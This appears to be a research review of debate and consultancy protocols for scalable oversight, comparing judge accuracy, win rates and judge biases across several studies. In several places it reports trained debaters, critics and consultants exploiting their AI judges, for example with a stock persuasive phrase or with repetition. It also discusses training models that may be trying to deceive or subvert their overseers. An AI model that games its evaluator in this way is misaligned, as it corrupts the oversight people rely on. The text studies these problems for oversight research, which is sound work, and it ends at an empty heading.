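Most of debate's lead over single consultancy at a given checkpoint comes from letting the judge hear both sides, which requires no debate training. A developer could get seven of the nine points by running the same consultant twice and showing the judge both transcripts. The case for debate training depends on the remaining two points, and on whether that gap widens as the models improve.

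### What the models learned

By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. But the consultant used 70% fewer quotes, although this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In the final version of the consultant, 98% of the quoted material in the second speech had already appeared in the first, even though it was prompted to present material the judge had not seen.

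Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debater's opponent accounts for the difference. To use invented numbers, a judge who reads only one argument might give an unsupported claim a confidence of 0.7 and a well-documented case 0.6, and consultancy training would then favour the unsupported claim. If the judge read the two side by side, the missing evidence would be more obvious and the documented case might win, in which case debate training would favour quotation.

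They add that if a simple tactic such as repetition works equally well for true and false answers, rewarding it cannot make the judge more accurate. The estimated gains of 14 points on each side are what one would expect from a consultant that relied on such tactics. An untrained judge also agreed less with the trained judge for consultants than for debaters, another sign that the consultant had learned habits suited to one judge.

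Other differences in training could also explain the contrast. The debater and consultant learned to imitate different speeches and were trained with different values of γ. In the second iteration, the debater also had a lower learning rate, which the researchers chose because the debater won more debates with it. They tried lower rates for the consultant too, but its win rate didn't improve. Each game had only one main training run, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast a second pair of runs would reproduce.

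### The one-turn experiment

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a separate debater and consultant that each gave only one speech. A one-turn debater speaks without seeing its opponent's argument, so the judge reads two independently written speeches, as in double consultancy. The two protocols are therefore identical at evaluation and differ only in how the speakers were trained. The debater's reward depended on how its speech compared with an opposing one, while the consultant's depended on how its speech did alone.

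At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. From halfway through, it was more accurate with every debater checkpoint than with any consultant checkpoint. The difference was statistically significant for every consultant checkpoint except the last.

This is the cleanest comparison in the study because it holds the judge and the format constant and needs no measure of skill. The higher accuracy must come from the speeches, and the obvious reason they differ is the reward. The exception is awkward, though, because it is the last consultant checkpoint, which had the most training. The consultant may have been catching up, or its result at that checkpoint may have been due to chance.

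The experiment also shows a problem with scoring each model on its own game. A one-turn debater is in effect a consultant trained on double-consultancy matches, and it writes the same kind of speech for the same judge as the one-turn consultant. But if each model is scored on its training objective, the debater gets a rating from matches and the consultant gets only a win rate, so nobody can tell from the scores which is more persuasive. The researchers could have entered both in one tournament and plotted accuracy against a single rating. The consultant would have been at a disadvantage because it never trained for side-by-side comparison, but the size of that disadvantage would have been useful to know.

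With one turn, judge accuracy in single and ensembled consultancy tended to rise with the consultant's win rate. The trend was noisy, with p above 0.15 for every form of consultancy, so it doesn't show that better consultants help the judge. But neither this trend nor the flat two-turn result gives any sign of the steep decline that Khan and colleagues found with a more agreeable judge.

Giving debaters a second turn, in which they could respond to each other, made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy. In one published debate, for example, the question is why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character who expects to build up a good-sized community. The other argues that they hope to make money, and quotes a grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. In the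 second turn, each says that the other has misread its quotation and that the story never mentions the other motive.

Arnesen and colleagues found apparent refutations in the transcripts but little evidence that they influenced verdicts. This is not surprising, because a judge who cannot see the story cannot check a claim about what is missing from it. In this experiment, the opponent seems to have mattered mainly during training, by changing which speeches earned a reward, rather than by exposing lies to the judge, which is how debate was supposed to work.

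### Why accounts of the 2023 Anthropic experiment differ

Only one earlier project had trained models to debate for scalable oversight. Ansh Radhakrishnan described it in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. Later accounts of its results seem to contradict each other. Bowman, who worked on the same research programme, reports that judge accuracy improved from 73% to 78% during training. Kenton and colleagues call the results promising in their 2024 study. Arnesen and colleagues write that the project failed to show a significant increase in accuracy.

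The debaters were versions of Claude 2, and each wrote one argument about a hidden story without seeing its opponent's. After each debate, reinforcement learning rewarded the argument for the answer the judge favoured and penalised the other by the same amount. The amount was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, expressed as log-odds. The judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments.

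| Stage of judge training | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The rows are stages of the judge's training, and each figure averages over all the debaters, weak and strong. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% therefore shows that the judge got better at reading debates. The blind judge did not improve, so the gain did not come just from learning to guess from the questions. Radhakrishnan also held the judge fixed, plotted its accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, and found no strong effect.

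The later accounts address different questions. Bowman is right that the whole system became more accurate while its debaters improved by about 100 Elo points. Arnesen and colleagues are right that the update did not show that more skilful debaters make a judge more accurate, but their wording is too broad if it suggests that accuracy did not rise at all. The result with a fixed judge is the relevant one for deciding whether a protocol remains trustworthy as speakers improve. The 2023 experiment did not include consultancy, so it could not show whether consultants would have done any worse.

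The absence of a strong effect in 2023 is also compatible with the four-point gain at NYU. That gain came with a rise of about 262 Elo points, or roughly 1.5 points of accuracy per 100 Elo points. At the same rate, the Claude 2 debaters' 100 Elo points would have added about 1.5 points of accuracy, which is less than the standard error of about 1.9 points for 500 test questions. The comparison is rough because ratings from different judges and different pools of debaters are not on the same scale. Radhakrishnan thought the weak result probably reflected the limited ability of the models at the time, but a small range of skill would be enough to explain it.

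The Anthropic experiment raises doubt about whether an opponent stops a model from learning tricks. In early runs, when the judge was not being trained, debaters learned a stock phrase that swayed it. When defending a wrong answer, they granted that the correct one might seem right at first glance, then said that a closer look favoured their own. The problem went away once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debaters. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the model chose its own answers, the critic also learned to exploit a fixed judge until the researchers limited how much it could write. The NYU debaters also trained with a fixed judge and learned to quote more, but that judge had already learned from human verdicts on debates and consultancies. An opponent may discourage tricks only when the judge is good enough to recognise them.

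## How much of a consultant's score comes from the judge?

Replacing the judge can change a consultant's win rate more than training the consultant does. Arnesen and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultancy training. The judge in their experiment, a copy of GPT-4-Turbo they had tuned on human verdicts, sided with the imitation-only consultant 36% of the time. If the 72% refers to the same consultant, as the wording suggests, changing the judge halved its win rate. Training raised the rate by only 14 points, from 36% to 50%.

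A skill score depends on both the consultant and the judge. If a judge's habits affected every consultant equally, researchers could still use win rates to rank consultants. But some consultants benefit more than others from the same habit, and training can teach a consultant to exploit that habit.

### Tuning the judge on human verdicts

Models trained with RLHF tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Arnesen and colleagues thought a lone consultant could easily exploit this tendency in a judge, but that it need not matter in debate, where the judge hears both sides. The ordinary judge was also overconfident. Khan and colleagues had found the same problem, especially in consultancy, where even GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts were not very accurate. People who judged debates did much better. They were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

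The NYU team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier experiments. Each transcript came with a human judge's verdict and confidence, from 50% to 100%. The model learned to write the name of the side it judged correct, followed by a percentage. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each name instead of the percentage it wrote, because these probabilities were better calibrated. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. They also told the judge in its prompt that the consultant is on the wrong side half the time, and that disbelieving the consultant is not an insult.

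A 50% win rate suggests an unusually unconvincing consultant if the judge is agreeable, but it is roughly what one would expect from any consultant, skilled or not, if the judge is calibrated. When a judge is perfectly calibrated on a consultant's transcripts, its average confidence in the consultant's answers must equal the share of those answers that are correct, which the experimenters have set at 50%. Even a very persuasive consultant can't raise that average without making the judge miscalibrated. The win rate can still differ from 50% because it counts verdicts rather than averaging confidence. For example, a calibrated judge could give a confidence of 0.6 in 80% of sessions and 0.1 in the rest, which averages 0.5 but produces a win rate of 80%.

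The judge, then, seems to have started out too suspicious, and training raised the win rate from 36% to 50%, about what a calibrated judge might give. This makes the rise look less like a gain in deceptive power. But the consultant's reward was the judge's confidence, so once the average reached 50%, further training could have raised the average only by making the judge too trusting. Debate avoids this problem because researchers measure a debater's progress in matches against other checkpoints.

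Tuning matters most for a lone consultant, because in an ensembled match a bias that adds the same amount to both consultants' scores cancels without it. But a tuned judge may be well calibrated only on transcripts like the ones it learned from, and the 36% suggests that this judge was already miscalibrated on the NYU consultant. Researchers could retune the judge for each new consultant, but every retuning changes the scale, so they would have to rescore all the earlier consultants.

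A judge tuned on human verdicts also learns people's mistakes. The NYU team estimates that roughly 10% of the verdicts used for tuning may have been wrong. That is acceptable if the judge is a stand-in for people, but less so if it is meant to find the truth. Khan and colleagues instead tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct answers to 569 examples from human debates, which made it about as accurate a judge as Claude 2.1. Tuning it to imitate people's written reasoning made it worse.

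Another remedy removes the judge's overall impression from the decision. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol for a single model in which acceptance depends only on passed checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were at most one half and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five of them at most about 3% of the time. This suits a lone consultant well, because eloquence alone would no longer be enough for acceptance. But the judge must be able to carry out the checks, and a judge who cannot see the story can check little beyond whether a quotation is real.

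### Does persuasion carry over to another judge?

If training teaches a consultant to argue better in general, its win rate should rise with other judges too. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by having an untuned GPT-4o judge their checkpoints and comparing the resulting win rates with those from the tuned judge. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters, who improved in almost the same pattern under both judges, and 0.51 for consultants.

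The researchers suggest that the consultant was learning to convince the judge it trained against, while the debater was learning to argue in ways that work on judges more generally. The consultant's growing repetition fits this explanation. But the correlation for consultants could be lower even if both models had learned equally general skills.

One reason is that the consultants' scores covered a narrower range. Their win rates rose by 14 points during training, compared with 36 for debaters, so the same amount of random error would change their ranking more. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that both judges respond to the same underlying skill and add equal amounts of random error, which are no larger for consultants than for debaters. If the correlation between the judges' scores is 0.98 for debaters, shrinking the range from 36 points to 14 lowers it to about 0.88.

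That leaves most of the drop unexplained, but the error was probably larger for consultants. A debater's rating is based on its matches against every other checkpoint, whereas a consultant's win rate is based only on its own sessions. A correlation across a few checkpoints is also very imprecise. For example, with six checkpoints, a measured correlation of 0.51 would have a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.93.

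The absolute scale of the win rate might also matter. If GPT-4o agreed with every consultant 20 points more often than the tuned judge did, the correlation would not change. But it would fall if GPT-4o agreed so often that the consultants' win rates bunched together near the top, or if some checkpoints argued in a style that made GPT-4o especially likely to agree. In debate, an agreeable judge helps both speakers, so much of this effect cancels.

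The cause makes little difference to someone choosing a judge, because either way a consultant's win rate with one judge is a poor guide to its win rate with another. It matters more for understanding what the consultant learned in training. Judge-specific persuasion seems likely to be part of the explanation, but the correlation of 0.51 is weak evidence of how large a part. A better test would be to compute the consultants' head-to-head scores under each judge and correlate those. If the correlation rose to near 0.98, the absolute scale would explain the lower figure. It would also help to use an untuned GPT-4-Turbo as the second judge, because GPT-4o differs from the tuned judge in both its base model and its tuning.

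### Longer arguments and the order of the answers

Judges also respond to features of a text unrelated to its quality, such as length. Khan and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and entered the six debaters in a tournament on 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose notably with length. This effect had made it hard to tell whether a new prompt or method improved the arguments or only lengthened them.

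To address this, they set strict word limits. They asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150, generating three candidates for every argument they needed. The target for consultants was 200 words, with a range of 140 to 300. One speaker could still write about twice as much as another within these limits, and Claude 2.1's arguments were further from the target length than GPT-4-Turbo's.

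A shared word limit removes most of the advantage of length between paired consultants. It also makes lone consultants' win rates more comparable, but those rates may still depend on what the limit is. If a judge finds 300 words more convincing than 150, lone consultants will win more often in a study with the higher limit. This makes lone win rates hard to compare across studies with different limits.

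The order of the two answers can also affect a judge's accuracy. When Khan and colleagues swapped the answers labelled A and B but left the arguments unchanged, some judges' accuracy changed considerably. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most sensitive of the judges they compared, and another model, GPT-4-Base, always chose A. Judging every transcript twice, once in each order, balances this out. This works equally well for single and double consultancy, since the judge sees two labelled answers in both. Double consultancy also requires swapping the order of the speeches.

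Swapping the order removes the unfair advantage but can't make up for information that the judge never used. If GPT-4-Base judged in both orders, every consultant would have a win rate of exactly 50%.

### Judges that favour their own model family

A language model may also prefer its own text or that of related models. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign in their tournament that judges ranked debaters built on the judge's own model more highly, although changing the judge changed some rankings. They add that self-preference is not a problem in self-play debates, because both debaters are the same model.

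That argument does not apply to consultancy. In their main consultancy experiment, GPT-4-Turbo judged a lone GPT-4-Turbo consultant, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo selected the consultant's arguments. If the judge favoured its own writing, nothing in the protocol would have offset this, so self-preference might have contributed to the strongest consultants' win rates of over 90%.

In later studies of ordinary chatbot answers, self-preference varies widely between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrate their own answers, while some earlier Claude models show almost no bias and Llama 3 8B underrates its own. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on one benchmark ranged from −38% to +90% across judges. The lack of a clear effect among Khan and colleagues' judges is therefore only weak evidence that other models don't favor their own answers.

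A judge's bias towards its own answers is difficult to measure because a good model's answers may deserve a high rank. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with the rankings that outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

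Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias in the medical study, so judges seem to favour a familiar style even without labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a way to test this by recording the probability each judge assigns to the text it reads and checking whether that explains its preference for related models. Familiarity could affect a consultant's score even when the judge and consultant come from different companies. The NYU consultant, for example, was a Llama model trained partly to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's speeches, and its judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo.

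The most practical remedy is to use judges from several unrelated families and leave out any related to the consultant. This works for both lone consultants and pairs. If two consultants are checkpoints of the same model, comparing them head-to-head also cancels much of the bias, provided training has not made one of them sound more like the judge. A head-to-head comparison does not help when the consultants come from different families and the judge is related to only one of them.

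### Which consultants a judge can tell apart

Some judges barely distinguish between strong and weak consultants. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that a GPT-4o judge did better with a stronger consultant and worse with a weaker one, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was swayed equally by both. A judge like Qwen-2.5-7B would probably give the two consultants similar win rates. Comparing them head to head under ensembled consultancy would not help much, because their scores would also differ little.

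A stronger judge would distinguish the two consultants better, but the score would then measure how well they persuade that judge. If people plan to rely on the weaker judge, knowing that both consultants persuade it equally well may be more useful.

The wording of the judge's instructions can affect the results even when the judge model stays the same. Elasky and colleagues reran one of their coding experiments with the same speaker models but a simpler judge prompt. Judgments after consultancy improved, while those after debate hardly changed, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Using one judge prompt throughout a study makes its consultants comparable, but trying several would show how much the level of their scores depends on the wording.

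Human and AI judges can also disagree about which models are persuasive. Claude 2.1's rating from AI judges was much closer to GPT-4-Turbo's than to GPT-3.5's. When Khan and colleagues tested the three models on people, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 scored close together, both well below GPT-4-Turbo.

This comparison is indirect because people never judged a match between any two of these models. The researchers instead inferred persuasiveness from how accurate people were with each one. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 also argued about different questions from GPT-4-Turbo. Still, the comparison is a good reason to have people judge a sample of the same sessions or matches whenever a score is meant to predict the effect on people. The sample can show whether people rank the consultants in the same order as the model judge does. If each consultant argues alone, it can also show whether people believe the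 consultant as often as the model judge does, which matters more if people are going to rely on it.

### When do consultants help a weak judge?

So far, a better judge has meant a more trustworthy result. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proves, under strong assumptions, that the judge's ability hardly matters in one protocol. Two consultants begin with different answers, one of which is correct. Both honestly try to find the truth, and each can switch to the other's answer as they discuss the question. The judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer. In the debate used for comparison, neither speaker can switch.

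The first theorem shows that a judge can count on such advice only if the judge is less capable than the better consultant. Here, counting on the advice means that no way of running the discussion would leave the judge worse off than deciding alone, and at least one would leave it better off. The proof uses a single case, in which the consultants are no better than chance, both adopt the first one's answer, and the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on. In that case, a judge who does better than chance when deciding alone would do worse by listening to them.

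The condition is necessary, but meeting it does not make the advice safe. Suppose one consultant is right on 70% of the disputed questions, the other on 30%, and the judge on 40% when working alone. The judge is weaker than the better consultant, as the theorem requires. But if both consultants settle on the weaker one's answer and the judge accepts it, the judge's accuracy falls to 30%.

The second theorem explains why the judge's ability may hardly matter. It assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree, and otherwise nearly always picks one of their two answers. Let T be the share of questions on which they end up agreeing on the correct answer, D the share on which they still disagree, and q the chance that the judge then picks the correct one. Leaving out small error terms,

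judge accuracy ≈ T + qD

The judge's ability affects only q. If the consultants still disagree on 4% of questions, replacing a judge who guesses with one who is always right adds just two percentage points to the score.

By the third theorem, this protocol is at least as accurate as debate if the judge is weak enough and the consultants' confidence is well calibrated. For each consultant, β is the average squared difference between its confidence in the correct answer and a score that is 1 if it ends up choosing that answer and 0 if it does not. If the consultant always chooses the answer it thinks more likely, the difference is at least one half for every wrong choice, and its square is at least one quarter. The chance of a wrong choice is therefore at most 4β, and the chance that both consultants end up right is at least 1 − 8β. A very weak judge of a debate is right about half the time,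 so the proof guarantees an advantage over debate only if β is below 1/16, or 0.0625.

The experiments could not meet that condition. The researchers recorded the consultants' confidence as low, medium or high and converted these to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of (1 − 0.75)², or exactly 0.0625. The measured β ranged from 0.068 to 0.549 across different kinds of decision. The theorem may still explain why the protocol works, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

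These used 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Protocol | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Always taking the better consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6%, but to do this a judge would need to know which consultant was better. When the researchers varied the judge for one pair of consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with more capable ones.

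None of this makes a lone consultant's score less dependent on the judge, because the theorems apply only when two honest speakers start out disagreeing. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also added little scrutiny. It accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the consultants agreed, although more than a third of its final answers were wrong. A judge like this would probably accept a false answer if two dishonest consultants agreed on it.

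## What should be measured when the consultant chooses its own answer?

In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, so its win rate depends partly on how often it picks the right one. A consultant that is usually right will usually win, even if it is bad at misleading people. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often the consultant chooses correctly, how often the judge accepts its right answers, and how often the judge accepts its wrong ones.

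### The case for open consultancy

Recchia and colleagues credit the term "open consultancy" to Fabien Roger, who proposed the method in 2024 as a way to train a model that its developers do not trust.

1. The model picks one of two answers and writes a justification for it.
2. A trusted judge, who knows less than the model, reads the justification and says how likely the answer is to be correct.
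3. Training rewards the model according to that probability.
4. After training, the developers ask new questions and use whichever answers the model picks.

The judge is not involved in the last step, so success depends on how often the trained model picks the right answer. Judge accuracy matters only through its effect on training.

Roger argues that this can work even if the model would prefer to deceive. Suppose the judge would give the right answer a probability of 0.8 after reading the best case for it, and the wrong answer 0.7 after reading the best case for that one. A model that maximizes its reward will pick the right answer. In ordinary consultancy, the same judge would believe either case and be right half the time.

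Roger also argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. In one of his toy models, the truth is slightly easier to defend on average, but the judge's reactions are very noisy. If the average advantage is 0.2 standard deviations, a judge who compares one case for each answer will choose the right answer only about 56% of the time. A consultant that can predict the averages but not the noise will choose it every time. The model assumes that a case is equally convincing with or without the opposing case beside it, which Roger admits is unrealistic.

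Another of his examples is a mathematical claim that only a long calculation can settle. A debater with an assigned side can't safely do the calculation in front of the judge, because the result may contradict that side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose its answer.

Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with proper training, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY story questions. None of the experiments below tests that prediction.

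### Khan's objections

Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, replied that how persuasive an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol. He says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two, and comparing them helps expose the false one.

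If Khan is right, the truth is not guaranteed to be easier to defend in consultancy. When it is harder to defend, open consultancy does worse than ordinary consultancy. Suppose the judge would give 0.7 to the case for the right answer and 0.8 to the case for the wrong one. A model trained to maximise its reward will always pick the wrong answer, while random assignment would make it defend the truth in half of its sessions. (Khan's comment gives the inequality the other way round, but his argument needs this one.) However, Khan thinks open consultancy is the better baseline for AI control, which studies how to use models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. The main problems there are deliberate sabotage and a limited budget for checking, rather than the judge's lack of expertise.

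The disagreement is largely empirical. A fully trained consultant that knew its judge well would choose the right answer on exactly those questions where the judge is easier to convince of the right answer than of a wrong one. We can't infer the share of such questions from average win rates. Consultants in earlier experiments won more often with right answers than with wrong ones, but the wrong answer could still have been easier to defend on a large minority of questions.

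Training can also stall if the judge learns that the consultant is nearly always right. The judge may then accept every answer, so every choice earns the full reward and the consultant learns nothing more. Roger proposes that the judge score each justification as if someone had assigned the answer at random.

### Win rate and accuracy when the consultant is usually right

Let q be the chance that the consultant chooses the correct answer. As before, c is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and i is the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The win rate and the judge's accuracy become

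W = qc + (1 − q)i

A = qc + (1 − q)(1 − i)

The earlier formulas are the special case where q is one half. If the judge always agrees with the consultant, c and i are both 1, so the win rate is 100% and accuracy is q. For example, if the consultant is right 88% of the time, a judge who trusts it without reading anything will have an accuracy of 88%.

The limit on accuracy changes too:

A ≤ 1 − |W − q|

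If a consultant is right on 88 of 100 questions and the judge accepts 95 of its answers, at least seven of the accepted answers are wrong, so the judge's accuracy is at most 93%. If the judge accepts only 80, it rejects at least eight right answers, and its accuracy is at most 92%. A 90% win rate limits the judge's accuracy to 60% when the consultant argues for right and wrong answers equally often, but to 98% when the consultant is right 88% of the time, so a high win rate is no longer a warning sign in itself.

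Here are four invented cases.

| Consultant right (q) | Right answers accepted (c) | Wrong answers accepted (i) | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 88% | 90% | 70% | 88% | 83% |
| 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 88% | 90% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

The judge is equally discerning in the first two rows, so its accuracy rises by 23 points only because the consultant chooses better answers. The judge in the third row does no checking, yet it is more accurate than the judge in the second row, which catches 30% of the errors. The judge in the last row catches 90% of the errors but is only two points more accurate than it would be if it accepted every answer.

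Judging improves on always accepting the consultant's answer only if the judge rejects more wrong answers than right ones. When the consultant is right 88% of the time (q = 88%), right answers are about seven times as common as wrong ones, so the judge has to reject wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which it rejects right ones. The required ratio rises as consultants improve, and has to exceed 99 when the consultant is right 99% of the time.

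### Judges accepted the consultant's mistakes

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested open consultancy by reusing their existing consultancies, in which the consultant had argued once for each answer. They kept those where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. By this measure, the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

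These are corrected results. Kenton and colleagues released their paper on 5 July 2024 and a revised version on 12 July, after a reader's comments led them to find an error in their filtering code. The code had used the weaker judge's own answer to decide what the consultant would have chosen. It therefore kept the sessions in which the consultant was defending what the judge already believed, and replaced the consultant's q with the judge's. After the correction, the accuracy of weak judges in open consultancy rose to roughly what the consultant achieved alone, as the formulas predict for judges who accept almost everything.

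Kenton and colleagues found that the judges were about equally convinced by the consultant's right and wrong choices. If the consultant chooses correctly 88% of the time (q = 88%) and a judge accepts 90% of both right and wrong choices, the judge is about 80% accurate. It would be 88% accurate if it accepted every choice.

The comparison was open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and a second defends the other answer. Judges rejected wrong choices much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. Because most choices were right, the extra rejections of right choices could cancel out the benefit. On questions with a hidden article, overall accuracy was higher in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

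A developer who looks only at accuracy might therefore prefer consultancy, while one who looks at i would prefer debate. If the verdicts are used as a training reward, i seems more important than accuracy, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake it already tends to make.

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with ordinary consultancy. Judges handled right answers about equally well in both, but accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them, probably because questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average. Researchers therefore have to measure i on the mistakes the consultant actually makes, instead of taking both c and i from an experiment with assigned answers and changing only q.

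This study involved no training, and each choice was the model's best answer. The results show how judges respond to honest mistakes, but not what a consultant would choose after learning what its judge finds convincing.

### Adding a critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues also gave the second speaker a free choice. A proposer writes a solution and defends it, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then says whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about transforming grids of coloured squares. Nothing was hidden from the judge.

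| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

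The gains are in points of macro-F1, a score explained below. The three large gains are statistically significant. In those pairings, debate mainly reduced how often the judge endorsed wrong solutions. These errors fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, apparently as a share of all verdicts, while the rate of rejecting correct solutions stayed about the same.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the solution and that statement.

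Debate uses two speakers, so its advantage might come only from more text or computation. To check, Elasky and colleagues ran two independent consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own solution to the same programming problem. With the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). With the smaller ones, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

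This does not contradict the finding at New York University that double consultancy beat single consultancy by seven points. In that experiment the two consultants always defended opposite answers, so the judge heard a case for the right one. Two open consultants can both be wrong, and neither has any reason to look for flaws in the other's solution.

The size of debate's lead depended heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model and left the transcripts unchanged, consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. The lead shrank from 14 points to about three but remained statistically significant.

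One objection to the whole design is that a critic who is allowed to agree is not an opponent. The procedure looks more like grading with an extra reviewer, and it doesn't show how judges would cope with someone trying to mislead them. The researchers accept that their version of debate is not adversarial. In their follow-up data, judges often seem to have copied the critic. On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. That is a large drop, though some of it must come from the difficulty of the questions that fool a critic.

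### Why use macro-F1 instead of accuracy?

When most solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution still gets high accuracy. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by scoring the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" separately and weighting the two scores equally.

Each F1 score combines precision and recall. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of those verdicts that are true, and recall is the share of correct solutions that received the verdict. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. In terms of q, c, i and W,

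F1 for "correct" = 2qc / (q + W)

F1 for "incorrect" = 2(1 − q)(1 − i) / (2 − q − W)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

To defend the choice, the researchers gave the example of a judge that always agrees with a consultant that is right 60.8% of the time. The judge's accuracy is also 60.8%, which looks better than guessing. Its F1 for "correct" is 2 × 0.608 / 1.608, or about 0.756. Its F1 for "incorrect" is zero, because it never gives that verdict, so its macro-F1 is 0.378. The arithmetic is correct, but the researchers also said that Opus 4.5 behaved this way when it judged Opus 4.6 in consultancy. That can't be accurate, because they reported a macro-F1 of 0.615 for that pairing.

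In an online discussion of the results, a commenter objected that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge says "correct", even when the judge is only guessing. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One says "correct" half the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.50. The other says it 90% of the time and has a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, macro-F1 could favour debate even if neither protocol helped the judge.

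The researchers acknowledged the problem and estimated its size for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where 73.7% of the solutions were correct. The judge's verdict was "correct" in 86.4% of consultancies and 79.0% of debates. Random verdicts at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.487 and 0.498, respectively. The judge's greater tendency to agree in consultancies therefore explains about one point of the 14-point gain.

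Those figures are also enough to work out c and i.

| Larger Qwen pairing, code | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 86% | 79% |
| Right solutions accepted (c) | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong solutions accepted (i) | 62% | 33% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The estimated rise in accuracy matches the 7.6 points the researchers reported in their reply. In similar calculations for the two successful logic pairings, i falls by roughly 25 points and c rises by no more than three. Debate made the judge more accurate while lowering the proposer's win rate, because nearly all the wins it took away were for wrong solutions.

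The reply also used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. It equals c − i, which also determines accuracy under an even split. It is zero for any judge who guesses at random, however often that judge says "correct", so the objection does not apply. Debate's advantage remained significant on this measure in every pairing where it was significant on macro-F1. Of the single scores used in this work, c − i seems the easiest to interpret, though it combines two kinds of error that may not matter equally.

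In June 2026 the researchers added three pairings on competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy on two of them. In all three, consultancy was worse than showing the judge only the solution. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 0.641 with the solution alone and 0.535 after the consultant defended it. The defence seems to have made judges accept more wrong solutions. None of these experiments involved training, so a consultant that had learned to persuade its judge might have lowered the scores further.

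### Comparing win rate with the consultant's own accuracy

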